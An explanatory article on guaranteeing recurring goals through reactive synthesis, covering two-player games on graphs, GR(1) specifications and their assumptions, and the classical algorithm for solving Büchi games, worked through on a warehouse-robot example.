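# Guaranteeing that an AI agent keeps reaching a recurring goal in an adversarial or partly unknown environment

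## What it means to guarantee a recurring goal

A recurring goal is a condition that an agent must bring about again and again, indefinitely. For example, a robot must return to its charger for as long as it is in service, and a server must answer every request. Tests can show that an agent has reached its goal so far, but a guarantee is a proof that it will keep doing so, whatever the people, vehicles and other machines around it do within stated limits.

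Such proofs come mostly from reactive synthesis, a branch of computer science concerned with constructing a system automatically from a logical description of what it must do. In *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, Finkbeiner calls computer systems "reactive" if they continuously interact with their environment, as hardware circuits, communication protocols and embedded controllers do. The same mathematics applies to a neural network's learned policy, because the mathematics concerns only which moves are possible and who chooses them.

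### A game on a graph

The mathematical model is a game with two players, the agent and the environment. We choose the agent's moves but not those of the environment, which includes everything outside the agent that can affect the outcome. They play on an arena, a directed graph whose nodes are positions and whose edges are possible moves. A token sits on one position, and the player who owns that position moves it along an outgoing edge. This repeats forever, and the infinite path the token takes is called a play. *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) sets out this model and assumes that every position has at least one outgoing edge, so the token can always move, and that both players see everything that has happened.

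A strategy, usually called a policy in machine learning, is a rule for choosing the agent's next move based on the history. A memoryless strategy uses only the current position. The environment has strategies too, and a starting position plus one strategy for each player determines exactly one play. Chance can also determine the next move at some positions. If the adversary is replaced entirely by chance with fixed probabilities, the arena is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning.

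For example, a robot in a small warehouse has to keep reaching a goal position, and visits to D (the depot) and E both count. At positions A and C, a forklift decides which way the robot can go.

| Position | Who decides | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
| D (depot, goal) | robot | to A or C |
| A | forklift | to B or D |
| B | robot | wait at B, or go to D or E |
| C | forklift | to D or T |
| E (goal) | robot | to C |
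| T | robot | stay at T |

Suppose the robot always drives from D to C. If the forklift always leaves the way back open, the play runs D, C, D, C and so on, and the robot visits the depot forever. But the forklift may leave open only the way to T, a dead end. Bertrand and colleagues call a strategy winning from a position only if every play that starts there and follows the strategy meets the objective, so one failing play rules it out. The winning region is the set of positions from which the agent has a winning strategy.

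From which of the six positions can the robot guarantee that it visits D or E infinitely often, whatever the forklift does? Finkbeiner reports that the winner of a game with a recurring goal never needs memory, so a reader can find the answer by hand, checking only the robot's memoryless strategies. There are six of these, since the robot has two options at D, three at B and one each at E and T. From each position, either the agent has a winning strategy or the environment has a strategy that makes every play fail. (Rock-paper-scissors lacks this property because the players move at the same moment.) The answer for the robot comes with the method for solving such games.

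### Safety, liveness and "always, eventually"

Requirements on endless behaviour fall into two kinds. Safety means that something bad never happens, for example that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track. Liveness means that something good remains possible and eventually happens, for example that every train gets a green signal. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes the distinction precise, treating an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as a set of such sequences.

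- P is a safety property if every infinite sequence outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. The violation happens at an identifiable point.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence α has some infinite continuation β such that αβ is in P. No finite beginning is beyond repair.

Many useful requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of one of each. Finkbeiner's standard example, an arbiter that shares a communication bus between two clients, combines the two. The arbiter must never grant the bus to both clients at once (safety), and it must answer each request with a grant, immediately or later (liveness). A guarantee covers only what the designer wrote down, so a circuit that ignores the requests and grants the bus to the two clients in turn meets both requirements.

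A recurring goal is a liveness property. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, its form is GF goal. G stands for "always" and F for "eventually", so the formula means that at every moment another visit to the goal still lies ahead. Written out for a play π with positions π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on, the condition is:

for every j there is some i ≥ j such that πᵢ is a goal position.

*Conditionally Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Büchi Games* (2016) uses a definition that is equivalent on a finite arena. It requires that Inf(π), the set of positions that occur infinitely often in π, contain at least one goal position. This requirement is usually called the Büchi objective, after the Swiss mathematician Julius Richard Büchi. The play fails if and only if, from some point on, it never reaches a goal position.

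No finite record of behaviour can settle whether a play meets this condition, because the play could continue from any record by reaching the goal at every tenth step, which succeeds, or by never reaching it again, which fails. A robot that has returned to the depot ten thousand times may be on its last trip, and one that has waited at B since Monday may leave for D tomorrow. Bertrand and colleagues call such objectives prefix independent, meaning that adding or removing a finite beginning does not change whether a play meets them.

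A record that ends at T does refute the recurring goal when combined with a map of the arena, because the map shows that T's only exit leads back to T. A proof of success also needs the map, because it must cover every continuation that the map and the strategy allow. If the map omits an exit, the proof may be worthless.

An engineer can make the goal observable by adding a deadline. "Visit D or E at least once in every 50 moves" is a safety property, because 50 moves without a visit violate it and no later move can undo the violation. This property implies the recurring goal but is stronger, and some agents that keep returning forever cannot meet any fixed deadline.

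Reaching a goal once is a much weaker requirement than reaching it again and again. For a single visit, one i with πᵢ in the goal set is enough. A robot that starts at E has met that objective before it moves. To meet the recurring objective, it must be able to force another visit from E, then another from wherever that visit occurs, and so on. Some goal positions may therefore be useless, because the agent loses its chance of any later visit by going there. An agent following a winning strategy never enters such a position, because a play that follows a winning strategy stays inside the winning region, as Bertrand and colleagues show for objectives of this type.

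### Four strengths of guarantee

The strongest guarantee is a sure one, which means that every play the arena and the strategy allow meets the objective, however improbable that play is. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) call the corresponding guarantee for safety "absolute" and concede that it may be overly conservative because it treats improbable and likely events alike.

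An almost-sure guarantee means that plays meet the objective with probability 1. For example, a door on the robot's route might stick on each attempt with probability ½, independently of earlier attempts, and the robot keeps trying until it opens. The robot's passage is not sure, because the door could stick forever. It is almost sure, because the probability of n failures in a row is (½)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. If the robot must pass this door on every circuit, it still returns to the depot infinitely often with probability 1, but it will eventually overrun any fixed deadline. For most practical purposes, an almost-sure guarantee is only slightly weaker than a sure one, provided that the door sticks at random and not adversarially.

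A still weaker guarantee is that the objective holds with at least a stated probability, say 0.95. Suppose the robot has to cross a ramp once, at the start, falls off with probability 0.05, and afterwards works on safe, level ground. Its chance of returning forever is 0.95. If the ramp is instead part of its regular circuit, the chance of surviving n circuits is 0.95ⁿ, which drops below one half at the fourteenth circuit and to about 0.6 percent at the hundredth, and the chance of returning forever is zero. Any constant risk of irreversible failure on each circuit, however small, has the same result. Koenighofer and colleagues meet the same difficulty with safety and often respond by limiting the requirement to a finite number of steps, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery, but a goal that must recur forever cannot be limited this way.

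The fourth kind applies when the environment's behaviour has been estimated from samples. The result then holds with a stated statistical confidence. If it also comes with a stated margin of error and a number of samples bounded in advance, it is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. Suppose the robot has crossed the ramp 300 times, under unchanging conditions, without a fall. If the true risk per crossing were above 1 percent, the probability of 300 clean crossings would be below 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So one can state with 95 percent confidence that the risk is at most 1 percent. The 95 percent describes how often this method of inference leads to a true statement, not how safe the ramp is. A risk of at most 1 percent per crossing is still compatible with certain failure over an endless play, and no number of clean crossings brings the bound down to zero. Closing that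 gap requires an extra assumption about the environment, such as a known lower limit on every nonzero probability.

### Against which environments?

Each of these guarantees holds only for a particular set of environments. In the warehouse, the set contains every rule by which the forklift might choose between its two options at A and at C, including rules that depend on the whole history and rules designed to thwart the robot. It excludes a forklift that parks across the aisle at A and never moves, because the arena has no move from A to itself. If a driver did that, a proof about this arena would still be mathematically correct, but it would not help the robot.

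The same physical situation can be acceptable or dangerous depending on which set of environments the guarantee covers. Koenighofer and colleagues describe a delivery drone that flies between buildings in a south-west wind. In one grid cell, a drone commanded to go north does so with probability p and is blown into a building with probability 1 − p. Modeled as an MDP, this is a single environment with known probabilities, and the cell may be acceptable if 1 − p is small enough. They then replace the probabilities with an adversary that chooses where the wind takes the drone. The cell is now dangerous because the adversary can cause a collision whether the drone heads north or east. The adversarial model is useful when data are scarce because it needs no data about the wind, but it also rules out flights that almost always go well.

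A guarantee is stronger, but harder to prove, when it covers a larger set of possible environments. A designer can prove almost anything by making the set small enough, so how far a guarantee can be trusted depends on the evidence that the real environment is in the set.

### Where the problem came from

The logician Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem in 1957: given a logical specification of how a circuit's outputs must relate to its inputs over endless time, construct a circuit that is correct for every input, or determine that none exists. According to *The Church Synthesis Problem with Parameters* (2007), Robert McNaughton was the first to observe that the problem is a game. In 1966 he also proved that one can convert a nondeterministic automaton on infinite sequences, which may have several possible runs on the same input, into a deterministic one with a richer acceptance condition.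 *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025) calls that result the crucial ingredient of what followed. The game needs a deterministic automaton because each sequence of moves must lead to one definite outcome. In 1969 Büchi and Lawrence Landweber combined these ideas in an algorithm that decides which player wins and produces a winning strategy that a finite-state machine can carry out. Researchers then concentrated on finite-state systems, although Church's question was wider, as *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (2025) notes.

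The algorithm was far too slow to use, since its running time could exceed any fixed tower of exponentials in the length of the specification. In his 1974 thesis, Larry Stockmeyer called the search for an efficient method for its central step "foredoomed". Amir Pnueli's introduction of temporal logic as a specification language revived the subject, and in January 1989 Pnueli and Rosner (1989), in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, applied it to Church's problem. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs*, credits Roni Rosner with insisting in 1988 that a synthesized system must meet its specification against all possible environments, including adversarial ones. A specification is realizable if such a system exists, and a consistent specification may still be unrealizable. Pnueli gives the example of a system that must issue a grant exactly when a request will come later. A cooperative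 environment could make this happen, but the system could not guarantee it alone without foreseeing the requests. Synthesis from temporal logic takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and Finkbeiner reports that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Much of the later work therefore looks for restricted forms of specification that can be solved faster.

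## Stating the goal and the assumptions about the environment

Before a computer can construct a strategy, an engineer has to write a logical formula that states both what the agent must achieve and what it may assume about its environment. The form of the formula largely determines how long the computation takes, and the resulting proof applies only to environments that satisfy the assumptions.

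### From requirements to recurring goals

An agent may have several goals, such as a patrol robot that must visit each of two gates, north and south, infinitely often. The formula for this is GF north ∧ GF south, where ∧ means "and". GF (north ∧ south) would require the robot to be at both gates at once, and GF (north ∨ south), where ∨ means "or", would let it stay at the north gate forever. The warehouse goal uses "or" because a visit to either D or E counts. If the warehouse robot had to visit both D and E infinitely often, no strategy could guarantee it, because the only move out of E leads to C, where the forklift can send the robot to T.

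An agent with several goals may need memory. If the two gates lie on opposite sides of a crossroads, a robot with a memoryless strategy takes the same turn every time and keeps reaching only one gate. The designer can add memory in the form of a pointer to the next goal. The pointer advances when the robot reaches that goal, and returns to the first goal after the last. The robot reaches all m goals infinitely often exactly when the pointer completes its round infinitely often. The designer can therefore replace m recurring conditions with one, but this makes the arena m times as large.

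"Every request eventually gets an answer" needs a different device. Its formula is G(request → F answer), which is not of the form GF something, because what the agent owes at any moment depends on whether a request is outstanding. A flag can record that. After each step it takes the new value

flag′ = (flag ∨ request) ∧ ¬answer,

so a request raises it, an answer lowers it, and otherwise it stays as it was. The requirement then becomes GF ¬flag: the flag is down infinitely often. If some request never gets an answer, the flag stays up from then on. Conversely, if the flag stays up forever, the request that last raised it has no answer. The flag does not count requests, so a server with five waiting clients can lower it by answering one of them. The original formula has the same weakness, and a designer who cares about each client needs one flag per client.

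*Spectra* (Maoz and Ringert, 2019) presents a specification language in which engineers can use such constructions by name. Each construction adds hidden variables, rules for updating them and exactly one recurring condition. Dwyer and colleagues had earlier collected 55 formula patterns common in industrial specifications, and 52 of them fit this scheme.

### What GR(1) gives up for speed

Synthesis from unrestricted temporal logic takes doubly exponential time because it uses two translations, each of which can increase the size exponentially. The first turns a formula of length n into an automaton that tracks which parts of the formula must still be satisfied, and there can be about 2ⁿ combinations of these parts. This automaton also guesses how the play will continue, which isn't allowed in a game. The second translation removes the guessing by following all guesses at once. The resulting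 automaton's states are sets of combinations, and there can be about 2 to the power 2ⁿ of them, a number with 309 digits when n = 10.

A better translation would not help in the worst case. A short formula can require the agent to recognise whether an n-bit word has occurred before. To do so, the agent must remember which of the 2ⁿ possible words it has seen, and there are again 2 to the power 2ⁿ such sets. Some researchers argue that practical specifications rarely come near this bound, but an engineer cannot tell in advance which ones will.

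Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar avoided the problem by restricting the language. Their class of specifications, GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", contains formulas of this form:

(θₑ ∧ G ρₑ ∧ GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₙ) → (θₐ ∧ G ρₐ ∧ GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₘ)

The assumptions about the environment stand to the left of the arrow and the agent's guarantees to the right.

- θₑ and θₐ describe the start, for example that the robot begins at the depot.
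- ρₑ and ρₐ are rules for single moves. They relate the present values of the variables to the next ones, and G applies them at every step. In the game they determine which edges the arena has.
- p₁ to pₙ are conditions that the environment makes true infinitely often, such as "the corridor is clear".
- q₁ to qₘ are the agent's recurring goals.

The arrow means that the agent must satisfy its guarantees only if the environment satisfies the assumptions. Taken literally, this would let an agent break its movement rules today if the environment broke an assumption tomorrow. Maoz and Ringert therefore use a strict version, in which the agent must obey ρₐ as long as the environment has obeyed ρₑ. Only the recurring goals then depend on the recurring assumptions.

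*Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, by Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, gives an algorithm for finite arenas that solves such games with effort quadratic in the number of states. This is polynomial in the size of the arena, but each additional yes-or-no variable can double that size, so thirty variables may already give more than a billion states.

GR(1) cannot express every requirement. *A LTL Fragment for GR(1)-Synthesis* (2011) defines the class as specifications in which a deterministic automaton can check each assumption and each guarantee by passing through marked states infinitely often. No such automaton exists for "from some moment on, the robot stays out of the main aisle for good", so this cannot be one of the guarantees. Even when a requirement fits, the engineer often has to supply the flags and pointers that a general translation would construct automatically.

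### A blocked corridor

If the warehouse arena also has a move from A to A, the forklift can park across the aisle at A. It then has a simple strategy that defeats the robot from every position. It stays at A, and from C it always leaves open only the way to T.

From D, the robot can go to A, where it waits forever, or to C and then T. From B, it can go to D, go to E and then necessarily to C, or wait, which achieves nothing. Whatever the robot tries, it visits a goal position at most once, counting its starting position, so adding a single edge has removed every guarantee.

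A designer may reply that drivers do eventually move their forklifts. Written as an assumption, this is GF ¬A, which means that the play is infinitely often somewhere other than A. Only the forklift can end a stay at A, so the assumption amounts to saying that every blockage ends. The whole specification is a small GR(1) formula:

GF ¬A → GF (D ∨ E)

The robot now wins from D, A and B by driving from D to A and from B to D. Each stay at A ends with a move to D or to B, and from B the robot returns to D itself. The assumption does not help at C, E or T. The forklift can still send the robot from C to T, and a play that stays at T is never at A again, so the assumption holds and the goal fails. (If the corridor cleared at random, like the sticking door, the robot would not need the assumption for an almost-sure return.)

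The designer could have weakened the goal instead. Maoz and Ringert did this for a forklift robot they built from Lego, which was required to "always keep on delivering cargo". Because obstacles could block the robot infinitely often, they changed the formal goal to require that at least one of three things happens infinitely often: the robot drops cargo, someone is pressing the emergency button, or a low obstacle is in the way. The robot can achieve this goal, but it can also do so by standing in front of a low obstacle forever. Adding an assumption at least keeps the original goal intact and states the doubtful part explicitly, so a reader can inspect it.

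The Lego robot is also an example of a missing guarantee. One synthesized controller lifted cargo when it had already lifted some, which no rule forbade, and destroyed the lifting mechanism. Maoz and Ringert then added a rule forbidding this.

### The mine pump

A standard test case for synthesis is the controller of a pump that keeps water out of a mine. The pump must not run near methane, because it could cause an explosion. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) starts from four formulas, where X means "at the next step" and Y means "at the previous step".

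| Part | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | After high water, the pump is on | G(high → X pump) |
| Guarantee | After methane, the pump is off | G(methane → X ¬pump) |
| Assumption | Two steps of pumping in a row end high water | G((Y pump ∧ pump) → X ¬high) |
| Assumption | High water and methane never coincide | G(¬high ∨ ¬methane) |

They then add the goal that the controller always eventually clears high water, written GF ¬flag, where the flag is up whenever the water is high. They report that this goal is unrealizable because the environment could keep methane present forever, and the pump would then never run.

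The argument works only if high water and methane can occur together, which the last assumption in the table rules out. While that assumption holds, permanent methane means that the water is never high. High water without methane switches the pump on, and the other assumption then brings the water down. The environment can therefore win only if the last assumption fails, as it does in the deployment tests of Georgescu and colleagues. When it fails, the first guarantee must apply only to steps without methane, or the two guarantees would contradict each other.

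The missing assumption is GF (¬methane ∧ X ¬methane), which means that infinitely often there are two steps in a row without methane. The pump has to run for two consecutive steps to clear the water, and it may run only if the previous step was free of methane. The weaker assumption GF ¬methane is not enough, because it holds even if there is methane at every second step, and then the pump can never run twice in a row.

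The failed synthesis thus revealed an assumption about mines on which the goal depends, and Georgescu and colleagues count this as an advantage of the method. In their simulation, methane clears with probability 0.25 at each step and then stays away for another step with probability 5/6, so two-step windows without methane recur with probability 1. In a real mine, whether the assumption holds depends on the ventilation.

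### Assumptions that are false, or that the agent makes false

Adding assumptions until synthesis succeeds is dangerous, because a bad assumption makes the task easier just as a good one does. If the assumptions contradict each other, no environment can meet them. As *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) points out, the specification is then trivially realizable, so even a pump that never runs would satisfy it. Software can detect contradictions between formulas, but it cannot detect a consistent assumption that is false.

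Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, warn that engineers may choose assumptions mainly to make a specification realizable rather than to describe the real environment. Their example is a bus arbiter like Finkbeiner's, with the extra rule that it must not grant access while a third party has locked the bus. Synthesis succeeds under the assumption that the bus is never locked, but if someone locks it at the first step, every guarantee no longer applies. They propose assuming only that the bus is unlocked infinitely often, the same kind of assumption as in the blocked corridor example. This much weaker assumption preserves all the guarantees.

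The agent can also make an assumption fail. A specification of the form "if the assumptions hold, the agent reaches its goal" is true whenever the assumptions are false, so a strategy that prevents the environment from meeting them wins. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, give an example with two robots in a maze of six cells. The agent has to visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often, and the designer assumes that the other robot visits the lower left and upper right corners infinitely often. Both robots must pass through two cells in the middle to get between their corners. A sensible strategy waits for the other robot to pass and then goes through.

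The synthesis tool slugs instead produced a strategy in which the agent waits until the other robot has gone up, then drives into the lower left corner and stays there forever. The other robot can no longer reach that corner, which makes the assumption false, so the agent counts as having won without visiting its own goals again. If the other robot waits at the start, the agent parks in the middle passage instead.

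The wording of an assumption can lead to this failure. Suppose the warehouse designer had written that the robot *leaves* A infinitely often, which sounds like the same claim about the corridor. A robot stuck at T never leaves A again, so the assumption is false and the robot wins at a dead end. The proof is also vacuous, because the assumption implies the goal. The robot can return to A only through D, so any play that leaves A infinitely often also visits D infinitely often. The robot therefore wins from all six positions whatever it does.

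A second repair that Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel suggest for the arbiter has a similar flaw, at least if the environment moves first in each step, as is usual in GR(1) games. The repair assumes that the bus is unlocked whenever the arbiter grants access. If the environment keeps the bus locked while a client keeps requesting it, an arbiter that never grants access violates its guarantee to the client. An arbiter that grants access breaks the rule about locked buses, but it also makes the assumption false in the same step, which satisfies the formula. So every winning arbiter wins this play by making the assumption false. Spectra excludes this particular case because it doesn't allow an assumption about every state to mention variables that the agent controls.

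Majumdar and colleagues propose a more general remedy called non-conflictingness. After every finite beginning that the agent's strategy allows, the environment must still have a way to meet its recurring assumptions. Parking in the corner violates this condition, while waiting in the maze does not. No GR(1) or other omega-regular objective can express the condition, because it depends on which continuations remain possible rather than on any single play. Their algorithm therefore changes the synthesis computation rather than the objective. It has the same asymptotic complexity as ordinary GR(1) synthesis and finds the sensible strategy in the maze.

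Other researchers have changed what the agent must guarantee or what it may assume about the environment. In "obliging games", the agent must leave the environment the same freedom but must reach its goals even when the environment does not meet its assumptions, which makes these games harder to win. Cooperative synthesis first looks for a strategy that enforces both the assumptions and the guarantees. If none exists, it accepts strategies that need some help from the environment. Assume-admissible synthesis supposes that the environment pursues its own objective competently. Majumdar and colleagues suppose only that the environment meets its assumptions unless the agent prevents it. However, their method is limited to GR(1), while the other three handle all omega-regular objectives.

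Before synthesis, a designer can also check whether the agent could force the environment to violate its assumptions. Maoz and Ringert call a specification "well-separated" if the agent cannot do this, and they found that specifications without this property are common. Their tools show how the agent could force a violation and identify a minimal set of assumptions that makes it possible. The assumption GF ¬A passes this check because the forklift can always leave A, whatever the robot does.

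### Eventually, but too late

A recurring goal has no deadline, so a pump meets its goal even if the mine is flooded for a month before the pump clears it. A robot that returns to its charger once a year also meets its goal, although its battery would run out long before then.

In a game without recurring assumptions or chance, a winning memoryless strategy also limits the delay between visits to the goal. If the arena has n positions, the agent reaches the goal at least once in every n moves. A longer stretch without a visit would pass through some position twice, and the environment could repeat that loop forever, so the strategy would not be winning.

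Recurring assumptions remove this limit. Under GF ¬A, the forklift may block the corridor for ten moves on the first visit, a hundred on the second and a thousand on the third. The assumption holds because every blockage ends, but the time between the robot's visits to D has no upper bound.

To guarantee a deadline for the agent, the designer needs one for the environment. If the forklift stays at A for at most k extra moves at a time, the robot's route from D through A and B back to D takes at most k + 3 moves. The robot can then guarantee a visit in every 50 moves if k is at most 47. GR(1) can express both bounds with counters. The agent's counter records the moves since the last visit, and a rule keeps it from exceeding 50. Spectra offers bounded integers for such counters. The agent's counter has 51 values, so it may make the arena 51 times as large, and the forklift's counter may enlarge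 it further.

The bounded assumption is stronger than GF ¬A, and one long delivery can violate it. But that violation can be observed when it happens, unlike a violation of GF ¬A. For a robot with a battery, the bounded version is usually better, provided someone has measured how long forklifts block the aisle.

### Explaining why no strategy exists

When synthesis fails, the result "unrealizable" alone gives the engineer little help in fixing the specification. An unrealizable core can help explain the failure. It is a set of guarantees that no strategy can meet together, but removing any one of them resolves the conflict. In the mine, if high water and methane can occur at the same time, the first two guarantees in the table form a core. A specification may have several cores, and repairing one leaves the others in place, so *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (2021)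 presents an algorithm, Punch, that finds them all.

A core locates the conflict but does not show how the environment exploits it. A tool can show this by computing a counter-strategy, a winning strategy for the environment. In the blocked warehouse, the counter-strategy has two rules, "stay at A" and "from C, go to T". Counter-strategies for realistic specifications can be far too large to read, so Spectra's tools also produce a condensed graph, annotated with conditions that explain how the environment keeps the agent from its goal. The tools also let the engineer play against the environment step by step.

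Sometimes a list of the environment's moves is enough to show that the agent can't always meet its requirements. In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) give an example in which the environment picks an integer x at each step and the agent picks an integer y. If x is less than 2, the next y must be greater than 1. If x is at least 2, the current y must be less than x. If the environment plays 1 and then 2, the agent needs an integer between 1 and 2 at the second step, and there is none. Their method searches for such sequences up to a chosen length, including ones in which the environment reacts to the agent's earlier moves.

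A single sequence is not always enough to show that a specification cannot be met. In Pnueli's example, a system must issue a grant exactly when a request will come later. This requirement is easy to satisfy for any one future. The explanation therefore needs two futures that begin alike, one with a request and one without, so that the system's first decision is wrong in one of them. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) calls such a collection a counterexample set, and for some specifications the set is infinite.

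Rodríguez and colleagues restrict their method to safety. For a recurring goal, the explanation must contain a loop in which the environment can keep the agent from the goal forever, such as the move from A back to A.

Designers can also use counter-strategies to repair a specification. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement* adds assumptions that rule out the environment's winning behaviour until the specification becomes realizable. In the blocked warehouse, either of two assumptions would make the specification realizable for a robot that starts at D. If every blockage at A ends, the robot can circulate through A. If the forklift never sends it from C to T, the robot can drive back and forth between D and C and ignore the corridor. The designer has to find out from the people who run the warehouse which assumption, if either, is true.

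## Solving the game on a finite arena

Solving a game means finding the winning region and a strategy that wins from every position in it. For a recurring goal on a finite arena, a computer can do this by repeatedly finding the positions from which a player can force at least one visit to a given set.

### Forcing one visit

The attractor of a set U, for one of the players, consists of all positions from which that player can force the token into U, whatever the opponent does. A computer builds it backwards from U, one layer at a time. For the agent, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman (2008), in *Algorithms for Büchi Games*, define the layers as follows:

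R₀ = U

Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ, plus every agent position with at least one move into Rᵢ, plus every environment position whose moves all lead into Rᵢ

The layers grow until a step adds no new states, and the final layer is the attractor. The environment's attractor is computed the same way, except that an environment state is added if at least one of its successors is in the current layer, and an agent state is added if all of its successors are.

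In the warehouse, let U contain the two goal positions, D and E. The first step adds B, because the robot can drive from there to either goal. It does not add A, because the forklift may send the robot from A to B, which is not yet in the set. The second step adds A, because B and D are now both in the set. No step adds C or T, because the only move from T leads back to T, and the forklift can send the robot from C to T.

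The rank of a position is the number of the first layer that contains it, so D and E have rank 0, B has rank 1 and A has rank 2. At an agent position of positive rank, the agent chooses a move to a lower rank. At an environment position of positive rank, every move leads to a lower rank. The token therefore reaches U from a position of rank i in at most i moves, and the agent needs to know only the current position to choose each move. The computation is fast because it needs to examine each edge into the attractor only once.

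From any position in the attractor, the agent can force one visit to the goal, but not necessarily repeated visits. For example, E is in the attractor, yet a robot at E must drive on to C, where the forklift can send it to T.

### The classical algorithm

To get from one visit to infinitely many, the standard algorithm repeatedly removes positions from which the environment wins:

1. Compute the agent's attractor of the goal positions that are still in the arena.
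2. Collect the positions outside this attractor in a set called the trap. If the trap is empty, stop. The positions still in the arena are the winning region.
3. Compute the environment's attractor of the trap.
4. Remove that attractor, which includes the trap, from the arena and go back to step 1.

Every remaining position still has a move after step 4. If all moves from an agent position led to removed positions, step 3 would have included that position too. A remaining environment position keeps all its moves, because step 3 would have included it if even one led to a removed position.

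On the warehouse arena, the algorithm needs two rounds.

| | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Positions in the arena | D, A, B, C, E, T | D, A, B |
| Goal positions | D, E | D |
| Agent's attractor, layer by layer | D and E, then B, then A | D, then B, then A |
| Trap | C, T | empty |
| Positions removed | C, T, E | none |

Round one removes E along with C and T because E's only exit leads to C. The robot can safely visit E once, but it cannot guarantee another visit after that. D stays because the robot can drive from D to A instead of C. Round two repeats the computation without E. The robot can still get from B to D, so the attractor again includes B and A, and the trap is empty. The robot can therefore guarantee its recurring goal only from D, A and B.

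The ranks from the last round also give the strategy. At an agent position with positive rank, the agent moves to a position of lower rank, and at a goal position it makes any move that stays in the winning region. The robot therefore drives from D to A and from B to D, which is the only one of its six memoryless strategies that wins. Larger arenas usually have many winning strategies, but the algorithm returns just one. Shield designers therefore often prefer a strategy template, which describes many strategies at once.

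If the forklift can also park at A, the algorithm confirms that the robot cannot win from anywhere. A is now in the trap with C and T, because one of the moves from A leads back to A. All exits from D and E lead into this trap, so round one removes everything except B and round two removes B.

### What a finite arena guarantees

The algorithm also proves that, as mentioned earlier, from each position in a finite arena with a recurring goal and no chance moves, one of the players has a winning strategy and needs no memory to win.

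To prove the first fact, known as determinacy, it is enough to show that the algorithm assigns each position to the player who wins from it. A trap contains no goal position. The agent has no move from the trap into the attractor, and the environment always has a move that stays in the trap. The agent may be able to move to a position that the algorithm removed in an earlier round, but the environment still wins, because each such escape leads to an earlier round. The agent can therefore escape only finitely often and then remains in some trap forever. From the other positions that step 3 removes, the environment can force the token into the trap.

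The agent wins from the positions that remain at the end. The environment has no move out of this region, and every position in it lies in the attractor of the remaining goal positions. So the agent can force a visit to a goal position, make one move that stays in the region, and repeat this forever. In both parts of the argument, each player's choice depends only on the current position, which proves the second fact.

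Chatterjee and colleagues express a consequence of determinacy as an exchange of quantifiers. If, for each forklift strategy, the robot has a reply that wins when it knows that strategy in advance, then the robot also has a single strategy that wins against all of them without knowing which one the forklift will use.

The ranks also limit the gap between visits, often more tightly than the number of positions in the arena does. Let the winning region have w positions, of which g are goal positions, and let r be the highest rank. Each rank from 1 to r belongs to at least one position that is not a goal, so r is at most w − g. After a visit, the agent makes one move and then needs at most r more, so

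gap ≤ 1 + r ≤ 1 + w − g ≤ w.

In the warehouse, w is 3 and r is 2, so the robot is back at the depot after at most 3 moves. The forklift can force this longest gap by sending the robot from A to B each time. The robot easily meets a deadline of 50 moves. However, the proof limits only the number of moves, so it still holds if the forklift takes an hour over one of its moves.

### Ranks as a certificate

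An engineer does not have to trust the program that solved the game. If the program also outputs the ranks, a much simpler program can check the result, one edge at a time. It has to confirm four conditions:

- Goal positions in the region have rank 0, and all other positions in it have a positive whole number as their rank.
- From an agent position that is not a goal, the chosen move leads to a lower rank.
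- From an environment position that is not a goal, every move leads to a lower rank.
- From a goal position, the chosen move stays in the region, or every move does if the environment owns the position.

These conditions are sufficient because the rank is a non-negative whole number that falls with every move between visits to the goal. It must therefore reach 0, and every position with rank 0 is a goal position. For the warehouse robot, there are four edges to check.

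| Edge | Ranks | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| D to A | 0 to 2 | stays in the region |
| A to B | 2 to 1 | falls |
| A to D | 2 to 0 | falls |
| B to D | 1 to 0 | falls |

If someone adds the move from A to A, the check fails at exactly that edge, because the rank stays at 2.

A similar certificate can prove that the agent loses. It assigns each losing position a limit on how many goal visits are still possible, including the current one. The limit is 1 for E and 0 for C and T. It must never rise along any agent move or any move the environment chooses, and it must fall whenever the token leaves a goal position. The agent must also have no move out of the losing region. These conditions hold if the forklift always sends the robot from C to T.

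A successful check is equally conclusive wherever the strategy came from, even if a neural network proposed both the moves and the ranks. But the check assumes that the list of edges is correct, so it would not detect that the list omitted the possibility of a parked forklift.

### How long the computation takes

Let n now be the number of positions in the arena and m the number of edges. Each round of the classical algorithm takes time proportional to m, and there are at most about n rounds, so the total time is of order n·m. Chatterjee and colleagues give a slightly sharper bound, b·m, where b is the number of goal positions. This bound holds because if a round removes no goal position, the trap in the next round is empty and the algorithm stops.

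The classical algorithm seems wasteful because it recomputes nearly the same attractor in every round. Chatterjee and colleagues found a variant that searches for the trap directly, starting from positions that are not goals. On some families of arenas, the variant takes time proportional to n where the classical algorithm takes time proportional to n². It never does much more work than the classical algorithm, but its worst case is still n·m.

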